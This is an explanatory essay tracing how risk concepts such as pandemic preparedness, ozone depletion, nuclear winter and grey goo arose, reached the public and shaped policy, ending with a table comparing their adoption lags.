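AIDS ended the common assumption that modern medicine had conquered infectious disease. In the late 1980s specialists began to write about "emerging diseases", new infections that kept appearing as people cleared forests, moved to cities and travelled faster. Lakoff explains in an interview with Mahajan, *Casualties of preparedness* (2020), that AIDS came to look like a sign of what would follow. The concept of emerging diseases let governments treat separate surprises as one continuing danger that they could plan for.

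Pandemic preparedness took its planning methods from people worried about biological weapons. By the late 1990s American officials feared that terrorists might obtain anthrax or smallpox from the former Soviet weapons programme. Donald Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox, founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. He was the main link between security planning and public health, because he also proposed using the security planners' methods against natural outbreaks. In 1999 the federal government set up a national stockpile, at first mainly of vaccines and treatments for anthrax, smallpox and botulism.

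Henderson conceded that "the likelihood of an attack is small" but thought an attack would be catastrophic. It was hard to persuade defence officials of this, because they were not used to treating disease as a weapon and had other new threats to consider, including rising powers and the Y2K computer bug. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes how the biodefence specialists tried to persuade them with an exercise.

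### Dark Winter, June 2001

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve prominent Americans acted out the response to a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and James Woolsey played the head of the CIA, a job he had once held. More than a hundred people watched, including journalists. Over three meetings covering two simulated weeks, the players learned of an outbreak in Oklahoma City and had to decide how to use 12 million doses of vaccine. Actors playing newsreaders reported riots at vaccination sites, and in the scenario states closed their borders. By the end of the exercise, the vaccine had run out, the simulated death toll had passed 1,000 and the organisers expected another 5,000 deaths within weeks.

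Dark Winter's designers examined 34 European outbreaks of smallpox and chose the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a growing crisis, not because it was the most likely. Lakoff notes that no decision available to the players would have prevented the disaster. The exercise was therefore evidence that the country had too little vaccine and that nobody knew who could order a quarantine, but not of how likely an attack was or how fast smallpox would spread.

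The organisers of the Dark Winter exercise briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and members of Congress, and one committee chairman said that watching the video had been like being in the middle of a film. The government later bought millions of doses of smallpox vaccine and paid for a national programme of exercises. Dark Winter was only part of the reason, because the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters followed within months. Bourrier and Deml cite the 11 September attacks as a strong reason why preparedness spread in the United States and beyond.

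### Influenza plans and alert levels

SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003 before health workers contained it. At about the same time, the H5N1 strain of bird flu, which had killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997, began killing people in Asia again. In 2004 a WHO meeting of experts encouraged every country to write an influenza plan. The next year WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks, to cover any "public health emergency of international concern" instead of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised rules required every country to be able to detect and respond to such an emergency but provided no money for it. In November 2005 President Bush published a national influenza strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion.

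"Emerging diseases" went from a specialist idea to binding international rules in less than twenty years, and those rules came only seven years after Henderson's centre was founded. The first use of the phrase "pandemic preparedness" is harder to date, partly because planners had used "influenza plan" and similar terms since the 1970s.

The World Health Organization (WHO) ranked the danger from a new influenza virus in six phases, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described in its *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007). In phase 3, people catch the virus from animals but hardly ever from each other. In phase 5, there are larger local clusters of human cases, and in phase 6 the virus is spreading steadily through the general population. The phases measured spread, not how many patients died, so the CDC added a severity index with five categories.

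| Category | Share of sick people who die | American deaths if 30 per cent fall ill | What communities should plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 90,000 | sick people stay at home |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1% to 1% | 90,000 to 900,000 | the same, plus other measures for up to four weeks if local officials think them necessary |
| 4 and 5 | 1% or more | 900,000 or more | all measures, with schools closed for up to 12 weeks |

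In principle, this made a severe pandemic a usable concept, with a name, a sign (a laboratory-confirmed cluster of cases in the region), a size and a set of actions. Its weakness was that it depended on the share of sick people who die, which is hard to estimate early in an outbreak because doctors see the worst cases first and can't know how many mild ones they have missed.

### What did "pandemic" mean in 2009?

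A new swine flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and on 11 June WHO announced phase 6. Most cases were mild. Until early May, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase after a CNN reporter asked about it, and critics accused WHO of changing the definition so that it could declare a pandemic.

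WHO's pandemic announcement activated contracts that wealthy countries had signed in advance with vaccine manufacturers, and those countries bought nearly everything the companies could make. In 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier influenza guidance had taken money from drug companies.

The CDC's 2007 guidance is good evidence against the most serious version of the charge. It reproduced WHO's phases more than two years before the swine flu outbreak, and phase 6 already required only "increased and sustained transmission in general population". WHO did revise the phases in spring 2009, but both versions defined them by spread. In 2011, an independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 campaign, found no evidence of wrongdoing, although it criticised WHO for describing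 pandemics inconsistently.

The critics were right that "pandemic" was used inconsistently. WHO defined it one way in its alert system and another way on its public website, and national planners mostly had the catastrophe of 1918 in mind. According to Bourrier and Deml, many countries found that their plans helped with coordination but assumed a much deadlier virus and were hard to scale down. Countries also responded differently to the same announcement. France and Switzerland aimed to vaccinate widely, while Denmark mostly vaccinated people at particular risk.

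The description "mild" needs qualification. Laboratories confirmed about 18,000 deaths, but most victims were never tested, and researchers later estimated that about 150,000 to 575,000 people had died.

Many official reviews concluded that the response had been excessive. Some health officials accused WHO of raising a false alarm, and governments cut budgets after the 2008 financial crisis. WHO and its members began to use "checklists" and "steps" instead of "plans", and in 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four. Bourrier and Deml suspect that the experience made governments slower in early 2020. Their hypothesis is plausible, but Lakoff told Gilman that he did not know whether the experience had influenced WHO.

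WHO declared the Covid-19 outbreak an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and first called it a pandemic on 11 March. Only the January declaration had legal meaning, and WHO used it to call on governments to activate their plans. The word "pandemic" described only how far the disease had spread, but the March announcement had more effect because much of the public and many politicians treated it as the real alarm.

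### How the flattened curve reached the public

The CDC's 2007 guidance also contained a drawing of two epidemics. One rose quickly to a high peak, and the other, with schools closed and people keeping their distance, rose later and stayed lower. The drawing numbered the three purposes of these measures, which were to delay the peak while companies made a vaccine, to lower the peak, and to reduce total cases. The guidance drew on research by the historian Howard Markel and others into American cities in 1918, where early measures were associated with lower death rates.

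The shape was much older. Boumans (2021), in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, traces it to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick, who fitted a smooth bell-shaped curve to deaths from plague in Bombay. Their model moves people from susceptible to infected to removed, meaning immune or dead. What happens depends on *R*, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. If everybody mixes alike and almost nobody is immune beforehand, then

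share infected at the peak = 1 − (1 + ln *R*) / *R*

and the share infected by the end, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*).

| *R* | Infected at the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |

Reducing *R* from 2 to 1.5 for the whole epidemic more than halves the peak and prevents about a quarter of the infections. But if people return to normal while most of them are still susceptible, cases rise again and many of those infections happen anyway.

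The government tried to teach people about these measures in advance. CDC's *HHS Unveils Two Efforts to Advance Pandemic Flu Preparedness*, the press release for the guidance, also announced public-service advertisements. But "flatten the curve" remained a specialist phrase for thirteen years.

Then several people redrew the chart within a few weeks:

- In February 2020 Rosamund Pearce, a data journalist at The Economist, rebuilt it for an article on Covid-19. She kept its shape as close to the CDC's as possible because, as she put it, "once you've drawn these shapes, they look authoritative".
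- On 28 February Drew Harris, a population health analyst at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia, posted a version on Twitter. PhillyVoice (2020) reports that he added a dotted line for the capacity of the health care system.
- On 9 March the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles and the cartoonist Toby Morris published a version in New Zealand that showed what individuals could do. According to Te Papa, the national museum, people shared it millions of times, and the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, held up a printed copy at a press conference.

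The CDC's third purpose, fewer cases overall, was later dropped. Hamilton (2021), in *'Flatten the curve' was everywhere, but it didn't change people's pandemic attitudes*, attributes this to The Economist. But according to an account quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Story Behind the Coronavirus 'Flatten the Curve' Chart*, the CDC had already removed the three numbers when it updated its guidance in 2017. Harris warned in a post, reproduced in University of Miami's *Why the Flatten-the-Curve Chart Worked*, that control measures "may only delay cases, not prevent" them. That spring, CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, explained that a flatter curve assumes the same number of infections over a longer period.

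This was a reasonable caution in February 2020, when nobody knew whether a vaccine would work, but it made the measures seem less worthwhile than the CDC had intended. The popular drawings also optimistically showed the flattened curve passing just beneath the dotted line, whereas on 16 March researchers at Imperial College London estimated that moderate measures in Britain would still leave demand for intensive care at about eight times capacity. The drawings had no dates either, so readers could not tell whether they would have to stay at home for weeks or a year.

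Boumans has a more basic objection. In the 1927 model, an epidemic declines because too few susceptible people remain. In 2020, cases fell while most people had never caught the virus, so the decline came from changes in behaviour, and cases could rise again if people changed back. A smooth hump suggests a wave that will pass by itself, and Boumans wonders whether some politicians believed this. The real curves rose and fell several times, which supports the objection, but the drawing correctly showed that fewer contacts would lower the first peak.

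In July and August 2020, Nan Li and Amanda Molder of the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 500 American adults and found that 74 per cent knew the chart. Those who did were no more likely than the rest to intend to keep their distance or to think that people could control the pandemic. Li cautioned that the survey came too late to measure the chart's effect, because the chart was already everywhere and more than 70 per cent of respondents said they were very likely to keep their distance.

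### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, two months before the first reports of Covid-19, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international rules and general exposure to risk. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. South Korea was 9th, Germany 14th, Singapore 24th and New Zealand 35th. By the middle of 2020 the top two had some of the worst death rates among wealthy countries, and the other four had far lower ones.

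Studies of more countries also found little support for the ranking. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in Epidemiology and Infection that the scores were not correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. Another team found that countries with higher scores had more recorded deaths.

Recorded deaths are a poor test, however, because countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and better records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Covid-19 kills 3 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of other infected people, and that it infects the same share of people in two countries. If 20 per cent of people are over 65 in one country and 3 per cent in the other, the older country has about 3.6 times as many deaths per person. If the younger country records only a third of its deaths, the older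 country's recorded death rate is nearly eleven times as high, even though neither handled the epidemic better.

Later studies corrected for these problems and still disagreed. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022), writing in the Lancet, used estimates for 177 countries that allowed for age and unreported infections. They found no clear link between preparedness scores and outcomes, but countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), writing in BMJ Global Health, found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, after adjusting for age. Some of the researchers on that study had worked on the Index, but their correction for age and under-reporting was sensible. The Index probably measures something useful across the world as a whole, such as whether a country has laboratories,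 but it was a bad guide to which rich country would cope best.

Lakoff's explanation is that the Index and the plans behind it were too technical, giving little weight to social inequality or to what would happen if a president rejected expert advice. He also said that the Index did not measure whether a country had a functioning welfare state. It did include access to health care, where the United States ranked 175th, but high scores in other categories offset this in the total.

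He also told Gilman that the country had been "prepared for the wrong event". The American stockpile held antiviral drugs for influenza and vaccine for smallpox, and neither helped. But preparing for the wrong disease cannot fully explain the lack of readiness. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre held an exercise about a new coronavirus, and in 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus had found gaps in the country's readiness for an influenza pandemic. The gaps these exercises found were not filled. The American government had even ordered ventilators years earlier, but the contract went unfulfilled after another manufacturer bought the supplier.

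Taiwan had also concentrated on influenza. After SARS, its hospitals practised tracing contacts, sharing scarce supplies and switching overnight from normal care to an epidemic, and the government graded each hospital. These skills also worked against a coronavirus. Taiwan's success suggests that practice mattered more than predicting the right virus. But its people also remembered SARS, and exercises could not easily have given Americans the same sense of urgency.

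### Did preparedness take money from ordinary public health?

Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, made the case against preparedness at a workshop in the United States. According to the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019), he gave the example of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that had killed more than 500 people and attracted a huge international effort, while malaria had killed 20,000 people there in the same period. Sands argued that health security asks poor governments to spend money on diseases that might kill their people instead of those that already do. *Crisis!* adds that a focus on emergencies draws attention away from causes of epidemics such as dirty water and a lack of clinics.

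Counting deaths so far can understate the value of preparedness, since an outbreak that health workers contain will always look small afterwards. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, when the response came late. Sands still wanted governments to prepare for outbreaks by paying for laboratories, disease surveillance and local health workers, who would deal with malaria every day and notice Ebola when it came. Lakoff calls this "dual use" and considers it the best argument for keeping up spending between emergencies.

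Money spent on nurses and laboratories can serve both preparedness and ordinary care, but a stockpile of smallpox vaccine is useful only if smallpox returns. Some critics doubt that the two aims fit together as easily as officials suggest, because donors who fear an epidemic reaching their own country may not pay for the clinics that poor countries most need. It is harder to show that preparedness took money from ordinary care, since nobody knows whether governments would otherwise have spent it on health. People at one workshop described a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which preparedness itself loses funding once an outbreak ends.

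### The Pandemic Agreement in 2026

Covid-19 led to new rules fairly quickly. In 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations to add the "pandemic emergency", a legal category above the existing emergency. It requires a high risk of wide spread, overwhelmed health systems and serious social or economic disruption, so it includes the harm that the 2009 phases left out. On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly. The United States, which had given notice in January that it would leave WHO, did not take part.

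No country can sign the Agreement yet, because WHO's members have not finished an annex on sharing viruses and the products made from them. Poorer countries often find new viruses first and send samples abroad, then cannot afford the vaccines that companies develop from them. Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu in 2007 for this reason. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to settle how this would work.

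Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that in September negotiators still had not agreed on the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential". One open question was whether to exclude influenza, which has had its own sharing arrangement since 2011. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

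Political interest has since fallen. World leaders were due to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus at the United Nations on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected. Peltz (2026) reported in *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* that pandemics no longer dominated the annual meeting, even though Ebola was spreading quickly in Congo. According to allAfrica (2026), the General Assembly adopted the non-binding text on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against.

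## What happened to risk terms coined before the harm was seen?

Pandemic planners could look back to 1918, but some other risks were described before anyone had seen them happen. Between 1974 and 1986, scientists and engineers tried to warn people in time about ozone depletion, nuclear winter (smoke from a nuclear war blocking sunlight) and "grey goo" (swarms of tiny machines consuming the landscape).

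### Ozone depletion and the spray can

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in Nature that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and many spray cans, would destroy some of it. Almost nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

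Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had a chain of known reactions and figures for CFC production, but no measurement of any ozone loss.

Few people could follow the chemistry, but most American bathrooms contained a spray can, and sprays accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. Manufacturers called the theory unproven and wanted evidence of damage before any regulation. Shoppers didn't wait for that evidence, and in 1975 S. C. Johnson, a maker of furniture polish and insect spray, gave up CFCs. In 1978 the federal government banned them in most sprays, four years after the prediction and seven years before anyone published clear evidence of serious ozone loss. The ban was also cheap, because butane and propane cost less than CFCs and a pump or roll-on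 stick needed no gas.

Refrigerators, foam and electronics cleaning were harder to change than sprays, and attention faded once the sprays had gone. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss, from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

### How a measurement became a "hole"

Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey overturned that forecast in May 1985. By the early 1980s, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, Farman's group had 25 years of continuous Antarctic ozone records. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 300 units would make a layer 3 millimetres thick at ground level. The British graph, reproduced by RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, shows the October value at Halley station falling below 200 units for the first time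 in 1983.

A NASA satellite had also recorded the thinning over Antarctica, but the British published first. NASA's Pawan Bhartia showed a map of the whole thinned area at a meeting in Prague that August. Rowland called it a "hole", and in November the New York Times was the first newspaper to print the word in this sense. Unlike "depletion", the word gave people something to picture. But it's a poor description, since the ozone over Antarctica thins every spring and later recovers. It also encouraged the belief, which Kempton found in New Jersey, that the ozone layer and global warming were one problem.

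Molina and Rowland correctly identified chlorofluorocarbons as a threat to the ozone layer, but they expected a gradual loss, mostly high in the stratosphere. They did not foresee that ice clouds in the polar winter would speed up the loss.

### Did the image or the substitutes produce the Montreal Protocol?

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a title that kept the specialists' term. The protocol froze the use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the century, and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

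The encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* gives the image a central role in the agreement. Shanklin also thinks it mattered. In UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he calls the hole "absolutely clear cut" and recalls that scientists could show politicians a picture of it.

The dates make the image look less decisive. Governments had already signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the British paper. In 1987 some scientists still blamed the hole on winds or the solar cycle, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately set the hole aside because nobody could explain it. Aircraft flying from Chile then found high levels of ClO, the product of the first reaction above, where ozone was lowest. NASA announced this two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed.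 The hole made delay look reckless, but it probably had more influence on the later amendments, in which governments agreed to end CFC production, first by 2000 and then by 1996.

Cheap substitutes explain the ban on sprays better than they explain the treaty. In 1987 nobody sold a ready replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators, and the eventual ones cost more. But DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs were a small part of its sales, and American companies preferred a treaty to a domestic law because a treaty would also bind their foreign competitors. The 1974 forecast had given governments the reason to negotiate, and the expectation of substitutes made a 50 per cent cut tolerable.

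By then, the concept of ozone depletion was unusually easy to act on, because there was an instrument reading, a short list of chemicals and a few factories to regulate. UKRI reports scientists' estimate that without the Montreal Protocol, ultraviolet damage to plants would have left enough extra carbon dioxide in the air to warm the world by a further 0.8 °C by 2100.

### How smoke could cause a nuclear winter

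Research on ozone led directly to the next warning. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had shown how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and nuclear explosions produce nitrogen oxides. In 1982 the Swedish journal Ambio asked him to assess what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. He and the American chemist John Birks found less danger to ozone than they expected, because the superpowers had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones. *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) recounts that they then thought of the smoke from burning forests and cities, and calculated that it could make noon as dark as twilight.

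The general idea was older. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) traces it to a 1947 science fiction story in which dust from a nuclear war brings on a "Fimbulwinter", the endless winter of Norse myth. In 1956 the US Weather Bureau privately thought it conceivable that bomb dust could start an ice age, but neither warning had much effect.

Soot cools the ground because it absorbs sunlight but lets most of the Earth's heat escape, roughly the reverse of what carbon dioxide does. Rain washes soot out of the lower air within days or weeks. A fierce fire can push it higher, and sunlight then warms the black particles and the air around them, so they keep rising. In the stratosphere, where there is no rain, they can stay for years. A simple rule gives the share of sunlight that gets past them:

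share getting through = e^(−*k* × *m*)

Here *m* is the soot above each square metre in grams and *k* is how strongly a gram absorbs light, about 5 square metres per gram. Spreading the soot evenly around the world gives these rough figures:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Soot above each square metre | Sunlight blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 0.01 g | 5% |
| 50 million tonnes | 0.10 g | 39% |
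| 150 million tonnes | 0.29 g | 77% |
| 300 million tonnes | 0.59 g | 95% |

Real soot would spread unevenly and gradually fall out of the air, so detailed models give different numbers. But the shape of the curve matters for the politics that followed, because the darkness deepens steadily, with no point at which winter suddenly begins.

### "Nuclear winter" and its launch

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan turned the smoke calculation into a temperature forecast. Their paper is known as TTAPS, after their initials. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), the main scenario in TTAPS was a 5,000-megaton war, after which land temperatures would fall to about −20 °C within a month.

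Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes how Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections. The government scientists still could not put "nuclear war" in the title, so Turco came up with "nuclear winter". The censors had wanted something duller, but the new phrase named both the cause and the effect.

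The scientists then carefully planned the term's launch. On Sunday 30 October 1983, Sagan described nuclear winter in Parade, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million by Martin's figure. A conference for journalists, officials and business leaders opened in Washington the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. Fellman reports in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that Sagan told the audience he wished he were telling them "only a ghost story". Science published the paper on 23 December. Martin says the campaign spent at least tens of thousands of dollars on public relations.

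The organisers had agreed to discuss only science. When the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicidal, Sagan replied that this was a policy question but, when pressed, said that the attacking nation would very probably have killed itself.

An earlier warning gives some idea of what the campaign achieved. In the mid-1970s scientists reported that a nuclear war could badly damage the ozone layer, but they mounted no big publicity effort and newspapers paid comparatively little attention. The peace movement was also weak then and enormous by 1983, so the difference in coverage wasn't entirely due to the campaign.

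### The fight over the science

The launch was also easy to criticize because Sagan had drawn political conclusions before other scientists could read the evidence. He wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals below a "threshold" of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, the level at which he thought a nuclear winter became possible. TTAPS seemed to support him because it included a scenario in which a war of only 100 megatons froze the land. Martin points out that this scenario involved 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities, an attack that military planners would be unlikely to choose. Later researchers doubted that there was a sharp threshold.

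The model behind the term "nuclear winter" represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over land and left out the oceans, which would reduce the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better model and concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a more accurate name, though they still thought there was a danger.

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a propagandist and stressed how little anyone knew. Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, wrote in The National Interest that the peace movement had politicised the science. Turco replied that Seitz was really a stock investment consultant, which Martin found inaccurate. Supporters of Reagan's missile defence plan founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, and the institute later campaigned against climate science with the methods it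 had used against Sagan.

Martin's best observation is that the TTAPS scientists wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Better data could have narrowed the range of forecasts without settling how likely a catastrophe had to be before policy should change.

### Whom did it persuade?

Sagan's argument addressed the weak point of deterrence, which is that an attacker may doubt the other side would retaliate. Nuclear winter would harm the attacker even if nobody decided to retaliate, an idea that supporters later called "self-assured destruction". Anyone in Moscow or Washington who believed this should therefore have seen less need for new weapons. The Pentagon answered in 1985 that it could not lower its guard because it could not know what Soviet leaders believed, which was a fair reply under deterrence theory.

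Governments cited nuclear winter in support of policies they already wanted. Reagan used it to argue for missile defence, and the Australian government used it to argue for its alliance with the United States. The Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional climate model of a nuclear war in 1983. But in 1984 the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that there was no public sign that the theory had influenced Soviet strategy or civil defence.

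Robock, Xia and colleagues, some of whom worked on nuclear winter theory, argue in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023) that the theory helped to end the arms race. They quote Reagan, who said in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, and Gorbachev, who called the models "a great stimulus to us". Gorbachev was speaking about fifteen years afterwards, when he had reason to present his decisions as moral ones. Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins laboratory with close ties to the Pentagon, found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter changed either government's policy. The quotations show that both leaders knew the concept and took it seriously, but not that either would have kept more missiles without it, especially as the Soviet economy was failing.

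There is a better case that warnings of nuclear winter influenced countries without nuclear weapons. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, diplomats from more than 100 countries heard that a nuclear war on another continent could destroy their harvests. Robock and colleagues say that many of the diplomats had not known this before. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

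### What scientists say now

Research on nuclear winter had almost stopped by 1994. It revived in 2007 with studies of a smaller hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper air. Climate models gave an average cooling of about 1.25 °C that lasted for years, too little for a "winter" but enough to hurt farming worldwide. Scientists at Los Alamos then modelled the fires themselves and found that little of the soot would rise high enough to matter. A group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but it ended sooner than in the 2007 studies.

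The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study requested by Congress, did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own. It followed the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food, and found that uncertainty grows at each step. Nobody knows, for example, how much of a modern city would burn or how much soot would be washed out by rain as it rose. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause severe cooling, but disagree about whether it would get there. University scientists mostly think it would, while scientists at the laboratories that design American weapons are more doubtful. Ross suspects the laboratories' interests play a part, but there is also a real scientific disagreement about how cities burn.

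New results keep extending the concept of nuclear winter. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports a study in which a small war in the tropics did as much damage to ozone as a larger one between the United States and Russia. A United Nations panel is updating the wider assessment and expects to report in 2027, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). No federal agency has set up a research programme in 40 years, according to the abstract for an October 2026 lecture by Toon, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). After four decades, the term is famous and the danger is still plausible, but nobody has acted on it in a way that historians can clearly trace. Nobody can measure nuclear winter without a war, whereas an ozone reading at Halley station could settle the argument about CFCs.

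### Grey goo

Eric Drexler's danger had even less to measure, because the machines did not exist. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler, an American engineer, described "assemblers" that would build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds, the number of machines after *t* seconds is

*N* = 2^(*t* / 1,000)

Drexler warned that assemblers able to feed on natural materials might spread like pollen and destroy all life. He calculated that one self-copying assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and that in less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth if the raw materials lasted. He reported that people interested in the technology called this the "gray goo problem", and he wanted them to plan for it early.

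For fourteen years the term "grey goo" stayed mostly among enthusiasts and science fiction readers. Then in April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy took grey goo seriously enough to suggest giving up some lines of research altogether. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a murderous swarm of tiny machines, and in 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. Charles later wrote that he had never used the expression and considered the idea science fiction.

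Exponential growth made the grey goo scenario, in which self-replicating machines eat the living world, easy to explain and easy to exaggerate. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much heat such machines would give off. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would need around 20 months. Faster machines would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner. His calculation gave the scenario a timescale and a warning sign, but far fewer people read it than read Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*.

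Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that the "fingers" needed to place single atoms would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In their final published exchange, in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and the people around him of frightening children. By then the American government had begun a large nanotechnology programme, and the scientists who depended on it had good reason to keep their distance from Drexler.

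Drexler then tried to retire the "grey goo" scenario. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a molecular factory could be a fixed desktop machine, unable to move about or feed on natural materials. Nobody would need to build a free-living replicator, and governments could prohibit building one. They thought that new weapons and an arms race were likelier dangers, because armies would pay for the weapons. Drexler told Nature that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

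Grey goo did lead to one practical rule. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published voluntary guidelines against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Nobody knew how to build one, so the guidelines restricted no existing work. The headlines of 2003 may also have indirectly helped prompt the British government to ask the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology that June. Their survey found that only 29 per cent of British people had heard of nanotechnology. The final report, published in July 2004, discussed grey goo briefly and gave much more attention to the risks of nanoparticles already on sale, some of them in sunscreens, which it wanted regulators to assess as new chemicals.

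## Why were some terms fast and others slow, and did the words change policy?

"Nuclear winter" reached a mass readership the year it was launched, while "greenhouse effect" took more than eighty years to reach most Americans. The seven terms compare as follows.

| Term | First specialist use | Wide public recognition | First major official use | Lag to recognition | Lag to official use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
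| fallout | 1948 | 1954–55 | 1955, Atomic Energy Commission report | 6–7 years | 7 years |
| deterrence (nuclear sense) | 1951 | unknown | 1957, report to Eisenhower | unknown | 6 years |
| greenhouse effect | 1907 | 1988 | 1992, UN climate convention | 81 years | 85 years |
| pandemic preparedness | 1970s, for similar terms | probably 2020 | 2005, US strategy and international rules | about 45 years | about 30 years |
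| ozone depletion | 1974 | 1992 at the latest | 1978, US ban on most CFC sprays | 18 years at most | 4 years |
| nuclear winter | 1983 | 1983 | none in law, treaty or doctrine | under a year | none so far |
| grey goo | 1986 | 2003 | none | 17 years | none so far |

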